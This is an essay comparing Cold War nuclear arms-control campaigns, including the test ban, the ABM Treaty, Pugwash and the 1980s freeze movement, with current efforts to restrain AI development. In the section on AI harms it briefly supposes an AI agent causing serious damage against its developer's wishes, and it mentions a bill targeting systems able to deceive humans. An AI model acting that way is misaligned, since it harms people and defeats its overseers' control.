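Campaigners probably should not have held out for a complete ban. The two sides were still stuck on inspections, so holding out would most likely have meant more fallout and no treaty. A better criticism of the movement is that it had no second demand to keep its supporters together after it won the first.

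### Testing restraint since 1992

The superpowers stopped underground testing only when the Cold War ended. The US Congress imposed a moratorium in October 1992, leaving a tower in Nevada ready for a test that never took place. Negotiators failed to reach consensus on a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Clinton signed the treaty with the pen Kennedy had used to sign the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

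The comprehensive treaty now has 188 signatories, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), but it still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs. The five NPT-recognised nuclear powers have nevertheless maintained voluntary moratoria on testing since the 1990s. India and Pakistan have done so since 1998, and North Korea announced a moratorium in 2018. An international network of more than 300 monitoring stations detected all six North Korean tests. The network can confidently identify explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, according to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). That is a tenth of the smallest size the Geneva experts hoped to identify in 1958.

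Governments are now arguing about explosions below that threshold. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret, decoupled test on 22 June 2020, citing a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) reports that they put the explosion at about ten tonnes. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that they also believe China is preparing tests of hundreds of tonnes. China denies testing. The treaty's monitoring organisation detected two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. Inspectors might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

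The accusation matters because President Trump has used foreign testing to justify American tests. In October 2025 he announced that he had ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a senior American official who said Trump was responding to Russian and Chinese tests. Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, replies that American weapons laboratories see no technical need to resume testing. He also reports that an internal NNSA document from February contains a plan to carry out the president's order before the end of 2028. In September the agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests.

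### Which AI harm could play fallout's part?

Fallout was a useful issue for campaigners against nuclear testing because it came directly from the tests, it reached ordinary families, and scientists could measure it. Several problems with AI could play a similar role, but they differ in what would happen if companies fixed them.

Data centres are visible and local, and they already attract protests. A company can respond by building somewhere remote or generating its own power, much as governments answered complaints about fallout by testing underground. Harm to children from chatbots probably comes closest to the emotional force of strontium-90 in milk, but age checks and stricter rules could reduce that harm without slowing work on more capable systems. Job losses are more closely tied to what AI can do, so companies would find them harder to avoid while making their models more capable,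 although governments might compensate the people affected. Serious damage caused by an AI agent against its developer's wishes would bear most directly on the fear of losing control. It would be much harder to build a long campaign around such damage, because it may come as isolated incidents, whereas fallout arrived with every round of tests.

The closest AI equivalent of the 1963 treaty might be a ban on the public release of certain models. Outsiders can detect a release, as they could an atmospheric test, but they can't easily see what a company trains and uses internally. Companies might even support such a ban if their internal research stayed unrestricted, as the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on similar terms. Campaigners could reasonably accept that bargain if it prevented real harm, but they should expect to lose supporters afterwards and have their next demand ready.

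A temporary pause in training would carry the risk that Bethe's group identified in 1961. Developers could keep improving their methods and stockpiling chips, and whichever had prepared most would have an advantage when the pause ended. Monitoring only the training runs would miss those preparations.

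## Arms control experts and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1963 test ban left the superpowers free to build missiles, and both were trying to build defences against them. The US Army and Air Force awarded their first contracts to study an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) in 1955, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a book about government science advisers. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was putting interceptors around Moscow. Yet in 1972 the two governments agreed to give up almost all such defences. Soviet leaders faced no mass protest over the issue, so the treaty is probably the best evidence that experts can restrain an arms race by persuading people in private.

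### Why a defence could be dangerous

American strategists concluded that missile defenses could make war more likely, even though they only shoot down incoming missiles.

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 long-range warheads, and 100 would be enough to wreck either country. Whichever side fires first can destroy 800 of the other's warheads on the ground, leaving 200 for the reply. Then each side builds interceptors that can stop 150 warheads. The table shows how many warheads could get through to A.

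| | If B fires first | If A fires first and B replies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has a defence | 1,000 | 200 |
| Each side can stop 150 warheads | 850 | 50 |
| Each side then adds 150 warheads that the other cannot find | 1,000 | 200 |

Without missile defences, state A gains nothing by attacking state B, because even B's weakened reply would wreck it. Interceptors hardly matter against a full attack, but they stop most of a weakened reply. If both states have them, each has a chance of surviving if it fires first and none if the other does, so each gains by striking first and crisis stability is lost.

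The last row shows the damage to arms race stability. Either side can cancel the other's defence by adding warheads, for instance on submarines. Both have then paid for interceptors and extra warheads but are as exposed as they were at the start. Something like this happened when American planners responded to the Moscow defence by aiming more missiles at the city.

The example assumes interceptors that never miss. Real ones had trouble telling warheads from decoys, and a sensible leader would not start a war relying on them. But the other side can't be sure how well a defence works, so it has a reason to build extra warheads even against a bad one. Supporters of ABM systems had a better objection. They argued that deterrence might fail by accident, and that even a partial defence could then save millions of people. The stability argument does not fully overcome this objection, because it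 holds only if defences raise the risk of war enough to outweigh the lives they would save.

### How the experts' theory became American policy

In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles. Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, directed the staff of a 1957 government study of defence and came away convinced that the United States could not protect its people in a nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union kept matching its efforts. The economist Thomas Schelling turned these concerns into a general theory of arms control. He argued that two enemies could both gain by making their forces less tempting to attack.

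*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes the arms control experts as an epistemic community, a network of experts whom governments treat as authoritative and who share causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a preferred policy. The group had several factions, held together partly by common opponents. In Adler's account, it developed the theory of arms control at home, the American government adopted the theory as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty. The peace movement also helped, and scientists who would have preferred disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure.

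Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had no experience to check the theory against. Adler thinks this is why expert models mattered so much. The lack of experience also made it hard to tell when the experts were wrong. Nobody has yet dealt with a superintelligent system, so AI safety researchers have a similar opportunity to influence leaders, and outsiders have the same reason to be wary of those researchers.

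Adler shows well where the idea came from. He argues against theories that explain agreements purely by the balance of power. The treaty is hard to explain that way, since it's not obvious why two rivals would choose to leave their own cities exposed. But Soviet leaders could have learned the American theory and still signed for other reasons.

### Pugwash and the Soviet decision

The argument probably reached Moscow mainly through the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. They began in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first meeting. Pugwash is the standard example of Track II diplomacy, unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival countries. Participants can discuss ideas that their governments have not endorsed and then take them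 home to officials.

American scientists argued against missile defence at these meetings, but the Soviet delegates were doubtful. Soviet military planners still hoped to strike first if an American attack looked imminent, so an argument about the dangers of striking first would have seemed strange. Soviet politicians were sceptical too. When President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin rejected the American proposal to limit defences, saying that defences save lives. The summit did lead to expert-level talks on ABM systems and long-range weapons, according to Sharp (2026) in *Three key moments helped build the nuclear order. Time to revisit*. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972.

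In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives Soviet scientists much of the credit for the change. His argument depends on four claims, some much better supported than others.

The best-supported step in the argument that arms control experts influenced the treaty is that American scientists changed Soviet scientists' minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation appeared deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after further informal meetings, two Americans who knew him found him much more sympathetic. Much of the persuasion took place outside the main conferences, including in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of them.

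These scientists must also have been unlikely to change their minds without Pugwash. Some Soviet citizens who never attended did come to oppose missile defence, partly from reading American articles. But they seem to have been unusually independent thinkers, and those articles mostly discussed American interests. At Pugwash, Americans the Soviet scientists had come to trust could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union, and could try again if they failed the first time.

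Evangelista's account also requires that the scientists put their case to their leaders. They could have, since several knew members of the political leadership or worked for people who did. A public disagreement between a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official at a 1967 conference attracted attention in Moscow, and government officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. But there is hardly any record of a scientist making the case directly to a leader. Soviet secrecy may explain why, so the lack of records is only weak evidence against Evangelista's account.

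The last condition is that the advice changed the decision. Two explanations of the Soviet decision are about equally likely. By the time of the negotiations, Soviet technical advisers may all have concluded that an effective defence was impossible. If so, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin, who wanted an arms control success, would have lost little by banning it, and would have signed whatever they thought about stability. Evangelista favours the other explanation, that leaders still had hopes for the technology and so needed a strategic reason to give it up. Soviet officials did use the Americans' language of stability, but they may have done so just to show that they were ready to negotiate.

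So the chance that Pugwash was decisive is probably below one half. Even if Soviet leaders needed persuading, American officials could have done some of it themselves during the formal talks. Pugwash's record is still impressive, given that it took only a few dozen scientists and the cost of some conferences.

The Pugwash talks had favourable conditions that similar talks between American and Chinese AI researchers may lack. The Soviet participants could reach their leaders, the two groups met often enough to trust each other, and both governments already wanted some kind of agreement. The Americans also had an argument they had already developed to pass on. AI researchers do not yet have an equally precise account of which capabilities rivals would both be safer without, so they would have less to pass on at a conference.

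### The suburbs and the Senate

Public pressure mattered much more on the American side. In September 1967 Johnson's administration announced Sentinel, a light defence of American cities against a future Chinese attack. His science advisers doubted that it would work, but domestic critics had been accusing him of leaving the country undefended while the Soviets protected themselves.

The Army then chose sites close to cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and residents objected to having them nearby. Physicists from Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, helped organise the opposition there. In January 1969 more than a thousand people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, to question Army officers. The new president, Richard Nixon, suspended Sentinel in February and replaced it in March with Safeguard, which would use much of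 the same equipment to protect missile silos in thinly populated states.

Nixon's decision to move the missile sites away from cities resembled the earlier decision to move nuclear tests underground, which had removed fallout and much of the protest, but this time opposition continued. Moving the sites satisfied people who did not want warheads near their homes. But the scientists had also argued that decoys could defeat the system and that the Soviet Union could cheaply add more missiles, and those objections applied to North Dakota as much as to Boston. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to block Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew cast the vote that saved it.

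Campaigners against data centres face the same problem, since a company can build elsewhere. If they also want to restrict the models that run in data centres, they need a second argument that applies in any location.

The ABM debate also changed what some opponents believed. Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, observed that people on the left who had been sceptical of nuclear deterrence became firmly committed to it, because it gave them their best argument against Safeguard. A movement can end up defending a doctrine it used to reject if that doctrine helps its current campaign.

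Scholars disagree about why Nixon signed the treaty. Peace Magazine's obituary of the physicist Richard Garwin, *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, says that suburban opposition forced Nixon to negotiate. The historian James Cameron broadly supports this in *The Double Game* (2018). He argues that Nixon privately valued nuclear superiority and disliked leaving Americans undefended, but that Congress would not pay for what he wanted. John Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) describes a more calculating president, who worked with his adviser Henry Kissinger to use the talks to slow the Soviet missile build-up while keeping the United States free to compete in technology, where it was ahead.

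Both historians could be right. If Congress was likely to underfund Safeguard, it made sense to trade the system away while Moscow would still give something in return. Neither historian thinks the experts converted Nixon to their theory of stability. The experts influenced him indirectly, by giving senators and residents good reasons to oppose a system he wanted.

George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, recalled in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy* that scientists had fought similar battles over military proposals in the committee's first years, but entirely in secret. In the same discussion, Wiesner thought that public debate had held ABM spending to "a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion". He had opposed the system himself, so the larger figure may be too high.

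### What the treaty limited

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States finished a Safeguard site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months. Each side relied on its own satellites to check on the other, which was practical because a nationwide defence would have needed large radars that take years to build.

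The treaty probably did little to slow the arms race directly. By 1972 neither government had plans for a defence against a full-scale attack, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly. Its main benefit was political. Together with the SALT I Interim Agreement, which both leaders signed the same day, the treaty made later negotiations easier.

The Interim Agreement capped missile launchers, but its biggest omission was a limit on the number of warheads each missile could carry. Engineers had developed missiles with several separately aimed warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. In the example above, 200 surviving missiles with three warheads each would send 600 warheads against 150 interceptors. The ABM Treaty removed this reason for building multiple-warhead missiles, but the United States was already deploying them, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

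Multiple-warhead missiles in silos, which START II later tried to ban, gave each side a reason to strike first, just as experts had feared defences would. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about their consequences. Arms control experts had succeeded in limiting missile defences, which neither side could make work, but had failed to limit multiple-warhead missiles, which worked very well.

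AI companies might accept a similar ban on a capability that none of them can yet build, since they would all give up little by agreeing to it. Such a ban might be worth having as a first agreement, but campaigners should check whether it leaves out what the companies are about to deploy.

The treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The old argument has resumed over Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a much larger missile defence. Lamb and Grego (2026) oppose the plan in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*.

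### Did the critics help build the system?

Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin are the best-known scientific critics of missile defence. Bethe had won a Nobel Prize, and Garwin, who worked at IBM, had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Both advised the White House. In March 1968 they explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could use decoys and other tricks against an ABM system. Many later scientists saw them as models of the independent expert who restrains the government from within.

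The Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson thinks this picture is badly wrong. His article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (January 2026) accuses the two men of continuing to work privately for the missile defence programme they criticised in public. Wilson had already made a broader case in his book *Strange Stability*. He told the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) that arms control experts represented powerful institutions, including weapons contractors, and used the idea of stability flexibly to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He said they always wanted more weapons research and worked hard to make disarmament look unrealistic.

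Part of the charge is that Bethe and Garwin submitted a draft of their 1968 article that supported the system, and the magazine's editors pushed them into opposing it, as Matias (2026) recounts in *Strange Stability*, a review of the book. Wilson says it is hard to know why they agreed, but suggests they calculated that they could publicly oppose the Pentagon and remain insiders.

The Hans Bethe page of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lists four hostile replies to Wilson's article. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had worked with both men, called the article an attack on their integrity. Herbert Lin titled his response "Facts and physics still matter". Richard Garwin's son Tom called Wilson's account "false and incoherent vilification".

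Barton Bernstein, the historian who had criticised the atomic scientists' priorities in 1946, wrote the reply that deals most closely with the documents. In *Responsibility in scholarship*, Bernstein (2026) accuses Wilson of making tentative statements sound firm. In 1960, for example, the president's science advisers wrote that there "may be valid arguments" for one ABM proposal, and Wilson dropped the "may". Wilson also says Bethe recommended spending $335 million on missile defence that year. Bernstein finds the documents ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been supporting a cut of $63 million. Wilson correctly says that a 1965 advisory panel report recommended more design work, but leaves out the panel's warning that deployment might leave the United States worse off in the long run.

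Bernstein's strongest evidence is a letter Garwin sent to every US senator in July 1969. In it, Garwin attacked Safeguard and wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." He was evidently not hiding his work on missile defence by then, although he sent the letter sixteen months after the *Scientific American* article.

Bernstein also doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. The interview summary in *Richard Garwin* (Aaserud, 1986) lists consultancies with Avco and Convair, which both did military work, but gives no dates. The questions about Bethe are hard to settle because the government has closed his papers to researchers for national security reasons.

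Wilson seems right that Bethe and Garwin never opposed missile defence outright. Bernstein himself says their 1968 article left room for a light system, and Garwin told the senators that he could support a different design. The evidence that they deceived the public for gain is much weaker. Bethe had also followed evidence against his own preferences before, when he confirmed a loophole that damaged the test ban he wanted.

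Wilson argues more broadly that experts who work with weapons institutions may honestly come to favour policies that those institutions can accept. The ABM Treaty fits this pattern, since it restricted deployment but allowed much research to continue. Many AI safety researchers likewise work for companies that say they must build powerful models to make them safe. Matias suggests that the terms "safety" and "alignment" could become as flexible as "stability" was, and wants people with secure jobs outside the industry to evaluate AI systems.

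I would not conclude that campaigners should ignore insiders.

### Advisers who lose their access

Bethe and Garwin could criticise Safeguard because their main jobs did not depend on the White House, although their access did. *Advice and Dissent* accuses officials of publicly misrepresenting confidential expert advice about both Sentinel and Safeguard. Advisers then had to either let the false account stand or break with the government they advised. Garwin spoke out against Safeguard, and then against a supersonic airliner that Nixon also wanted.

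Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973. His administration said this was part of a reorganisation to shrink the White House staff and move scientific advice elsewhere. Officials had also complained that advisers who had the president's confidence should not campaign against his programmes. The scientists believed they owed Congress and the public an honest technical opinion and could give one without revealing secrets. The committee had helped make the 1963 test ban and the ABM debate possible, and its members could no longer do that work from inside the White House.

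A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the same problem. On 9 October, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

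The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. A company needs rules to protect some information, but it can also use them to punish people who embarrass it. Either way, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

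The OpenAI researchers were in a weaker position than Nixon's advisers. Garwin still had his job at IBM when the committee closed, and he could keep making his case because it rested on physics that any competent reader could check. Much of the evidence about an unreleased AI model belongs to the company that built it, and a researcher who leaves loses access to new results. Companies could better protect safety staff by agreeing in writing, before any dispute, what staff may tell outside evaluators and who decides whether they have disclosed too much. Evaluators also need their own access to the models, so they do not depend on an employee's willingness to risk a job.

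## The American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

The experts behind the ABM Treaty had worked mostly through private advice and Senate hearings. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the same kind of expertise to write a proposal for the public. In her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", she asked the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on a "ban on all further testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons" and of the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Within three years, supporters of this freeze had filled New York's Central Park and won a vote in the House of Representatives, but neither superpower adopted it.

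### Why Forsberg asked for a freeze

Forsberg believed that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because such campaigns involved technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up. She expected a simple halt on both sides to attract "overwhelming popular support". Lovely recounts both views in *Freeze AI!* (2026), an essay in The Nation on what AI campaigners can learn from Forsberg.

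Anyone could understand the demand for a freeze, whereas voters needed some training to judge whether the SALT treaties' ceilings on various types of launcher were a good deal. The demand also united opponents of different weapons, since a freeze would block all the new ones.

Because the freeze would bind both superpowers, people who distrusted Moscow could support it. Opponents still called it a gift to the Soviet Union, but since they could not say that America would be disarming alone, they had to argue that the Soviets were already ahead or would cheat.

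A complete halt is also easier to check than a ceiling in some ways, because any new missile is a violation. Under a ceiling, an observer who spots a new missile must work out whether it puts the other side over the limit. American satellites could watch for new silos and missile tests, but they could not see inside warhead factories.

### From three districts to Central Park

In November 1980 Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other activists put a freeze proposition on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59 per cent of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Many people who voted for Reagan, who wanted more nuclear weapons, evidently also voted to stop building them.

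Remarks by Reagan's administration then helped the campaign gain many of its supporters. One defence official said the country could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everybody would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around" (to dig shelters). The coalition grew to include retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labour unions and people who mainly wanted to balance the budget.

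Henry Maar, whose history of the movement Lovely draws on, concludes that religious groups were its most significant backers. He calls the American Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". In May 1983 the bishops adopted a pastoral letter that called for a halt to new nuclear weapons on both sides. Churches had a meeting place in almost every town, and because their members came from both parties, their support made it harder to dismiss the freeze as a left-wing cause.

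On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people came to Central Park to support the freeze, and state ballots on it followed that autumn. David Cortright, a long-time disarmament campaigner, wrote for Notre Dame University's Kroc Institute that more than 18 million people voted on the freeze that year and 60 per cent supported it. The votes had no legal force, but they covered roughly a third of the American electorate.

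Sixty per cent is well below the 80 per cent that some polls found. Agreeing with a pollster is easy, but a ballot campaign gives opponents months to make their case. AI campaigners who cite high poll numbers for a pause should probably expect a similar drop.

### The House resolution and the 1984 election

The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. On 4 May 1983, with more Democrats in the chamber, it passed one by 278 votes to 149, but amendments had weakened the text. The most important amendment would have cancelled the freeze unless the two sides followed it with reductions within a set time. The resolution left the president to conduct the negotiations and did not stop any American weapons program in the meantime.

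Members could therefore support it with little political risk. Later that month the House approved money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have banned. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze in October.

Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states. His defeat does not mean that voters had turned against the freeze, since the economy was growing and Reagan had begun to talk about nuclear weapons much more gently. But few of the people who told pollsters they wanted a freeze seem to have chosen a president on that basis, and politicians could see that.

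### What the campaign changed

The freeze never became policy, and both superpowers continued to build new weapons. A separate campaign against the MX missile did better. Cortright says it helped to cancel a plan to move the missiles around Utah and Nevada and to cut the planned force from 200 missiles to 50. He gives the protesters only part of the credit, which seems right, since the Mormon church and local ranchers also opposed the basing plan. Still, this was the sort of single-weapon campaign that Forsberg thought the public avoided. It needed fewer supporters than the freeze because Congress could block funding for the missile without Soviet agreement.

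The freeze campaign probably brought arms talks forward. Knopf, the political scientist who also studied the test ban, found that Reagan's government had wanted to delay talks until it had completed a huge programme of new weapons. Under pressure from the freeze, it agreed to meet the Soviets sooner and worked faster on its own proposals. Talks on long-range weapons opened in Geneva on 29 June 1982. They produced no agreement for years, and the Soviet side walked out at the end of 1983, after new American missiles began arriving in Europe. Knopf took part in the freeze movement as a student, so he may be inclined to see an effect, but he claims a fairly modest one.

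The change in Reagan himself is harder to trace. In April 1982 he said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." That autumn he suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were behind the freeze. In March 1983 he urged evangelical ministers to oppose it, in the speech where he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". He gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984.

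Cortright points out that Reagan's tone had softened before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Gorbachev therefore can't have caused the early change, but the coming election or the war scare of late 1983 could have. The best evidence for the campaign's influence is that Reagan told his secretary of state in 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan was plainly thinking about public pressure, and the proposal he was considering went much further than a freeze.

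Knopf sees some evidence that the movement brought out anti-nuclear leanings Reagan already had. He also speculates that, more generally, protest can educate leaders, because a government preparing for talks has to hold meetings and write briefing papers, and its leaders then spend more time thinking about nuclear war. If he is right, a campaign may achieve more with a leader who privately shares its fears than with one it has to persuade.

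### Knopf's model of protest

Knopf bases his conclusions on a statistical test and case studies of the campaigns against nuclear testing, ABM systems and the 1980s arms race. He found that protest had the most influence on what governments talked about. Sometimes it made one proposal a priority, as the campaign against fallout did with a test ban. In the 1980s its effect was less specific. The public demanded that the government do something about the danger of nuclear war, and the government decided what action to take.

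As with the test ban, protesters had little say over the terms once serious talks began, but a president could need their help to win Senate approval for a treaty.

On this model, a movement that wins attention without getting its own proposal adopted leaves officials free to choose a response they prefer. Reagan's negotiators chose deep cuts that fell heavily on the land-based missiles the Soviet Union relied on most. AI campaigners who attract public attention could likewise get only a reporting requirement or a new advisory body. To get more than that, they would need allies inside government with a detailed proposal ready. Knopf describes how Cold War protest groups worked with members of Congress and backed sympathetic officials in internal arguments.

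He limits his finding about negotiated details to American-Soviet talks, which took place largely in private. Most AI rules are domestic laws, and legislators amend those in public. Campaigners might therefore have more influence over the details of AI rules, but AI companies would too.

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, estimates that the freeze campaign's protests raised the chance of Reagan's shift towards arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points. Harrison's estimate for the treaties that followed is lower, at 5 to 15 points.

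These figures are not very reliable, because Harrison spent only two to four hours on each historical case and acknowledges being uncertain. An early version of the method also measured protest's effect as if the protests had made each outcome certain, and Harrison revised the definition after a reader pointed this out. Harrison writes that Reagan accused the protesters of being Soviet dupes and later said he was with them, but Reagan said he was with them first. The ranking of effects is the most useful part. Like Knopf, Harrison thinks protest affected what the president said and did more than it affected the treaties.

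### The case against the freeze

The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Rothman (2026) reused the phrase against AI campaigners in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*.

The freeze had a strategic weakness that came from its simplicity. It did not distinguish between weapons that encourage a first strike and weapons that do not. It would have banned new submarines along with new silo missiles, and it would have kept all the multiple-warhead missiles that both sides already had. Supporters could answer that many of the weapons then planned, including the MX, were the kind that encourage a first strike. That is a good answer for the early 1980s, but it depends on which weapons happened to be next.

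A blanket pause on advanced AI raises the same problem, since it could block models safer than the ones already in use. Campaigners could reply, as freeze supporters did, that most of what is planned next is more dangerous. They could also propose exempting work that makes existing models safer.

Reagan's defenders argue that his military build-up pushed the Soviets to negotiate an agreement, because Moscow could not afford to keep up and wanted the new American missiles removed. A freeze, they say, would have given up that advantage before the talks began. The argument has some force, since the United States could hardly have traded away missiles it never built. But the Soviets initially responded to the missiles' arrival by leaving the talks, and they reached an agreement only under Gorbachev, who had his own economic and political reasons to want one.

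The campaign and the build-up both came before Gorbachev, so neither side of the debate can prove its case from the timing alone. They may also have worked together. The build-up gave Reagan something to trade, and the protests gave him a political reason to trade it, much as opposition in Congress had given Nixon a reason to use Safeguard as a bargaining chip.

Another charge is that the freeze helped prompt the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. He announced it on 23 March 1983, six weeks before the House passed its resolution, and it offered frightened voters a different response to the nuclear danger. Reagan had for years disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, so the freeze more likely affected the timing than the idea. Even so, SDI is a plausible example of a government answering public fear with a programme that most of the protesters opposed.

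### Freeze AI

Lovely recommends the freeze as a model for stopping what he calls the "Obsoleting Project", the race among companies to replace people with machines. He thinks Forsberg's proposal won public support because it was simple, ambitious and bilateral (it applied to both superpowers).

The main group using the freeze campaign as a model is Irreplaceable. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national labour unions launched it in August 2026 to push for federal AI legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). On its campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the group says that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This account omits that eighteen months after the march, the Soviets had left the arms talks and relations were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile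 crisis. The superpowers stepped back only after several more years and a change of Soviet leader.

Irreplaceable organised a national walkout on 20 October 2026, with rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. About two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at Purchase, a campus of New York's state university. There seems to be no published national total, but if those two turnouts were typical, perhaps one or two thousand people took part.

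That is tiny beside the 1982 Central Park march, but the comparison is a little unfair because that march came about two years after Forsberg's proposal, whereas Irreplaceable was about two months old. As recently as February 2026, a London march of around 300 people was the largest protest yet to focus only on AI's risks, according to its organisers in *one year of pauseai uk*.

The difference in who has joined may matter more. Irreplaceable lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and the consumer group Public Citizen. None is a church, and most are recognisably progressive. The nuclear freeze also began on the left, but its organisers had won over districts that voted for Reagan before they tried to hold a mass rally.

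Advocacy groups have since also sued for a freeze on frontier models until safety measures and public accountability are in place, as Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) reported in November. On 30 November the news site Semafor reported that an anti-AI group was launching a new campaign. Rothman, a writer at the conservative magazine National Review, responded the next day. He called people who want to freeze AI the technology's "most dogmatic opponents" and said they had settled on the nuclear freeze as their model.

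### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a similar demand into legislation. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who break the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

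The summary defines superintelligence more broadly than most people would, including any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI companies already sell models that arguably meet that test. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans. Forsberg's demand was easy to understand partly because everyone knew what a nuclear weapon was. The effect of a superintelligence ban depends on a definition that courts and companies would fight over, even though the ban sounds just as simple.

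Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group worried about superintelligence, called for "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors.

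### Is the demand bilateral?

The demand for an AI freeze mostly lacks the bilateral form that helped make the nuclear freeze popular. An announcement for a workshop at MIT, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), says the organisers of a student walkout want AI development paused until there is a plan for "safety, public oversight, and shared benefits", but it does not mention other countries. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) describes the students' demand as a "national freeze".

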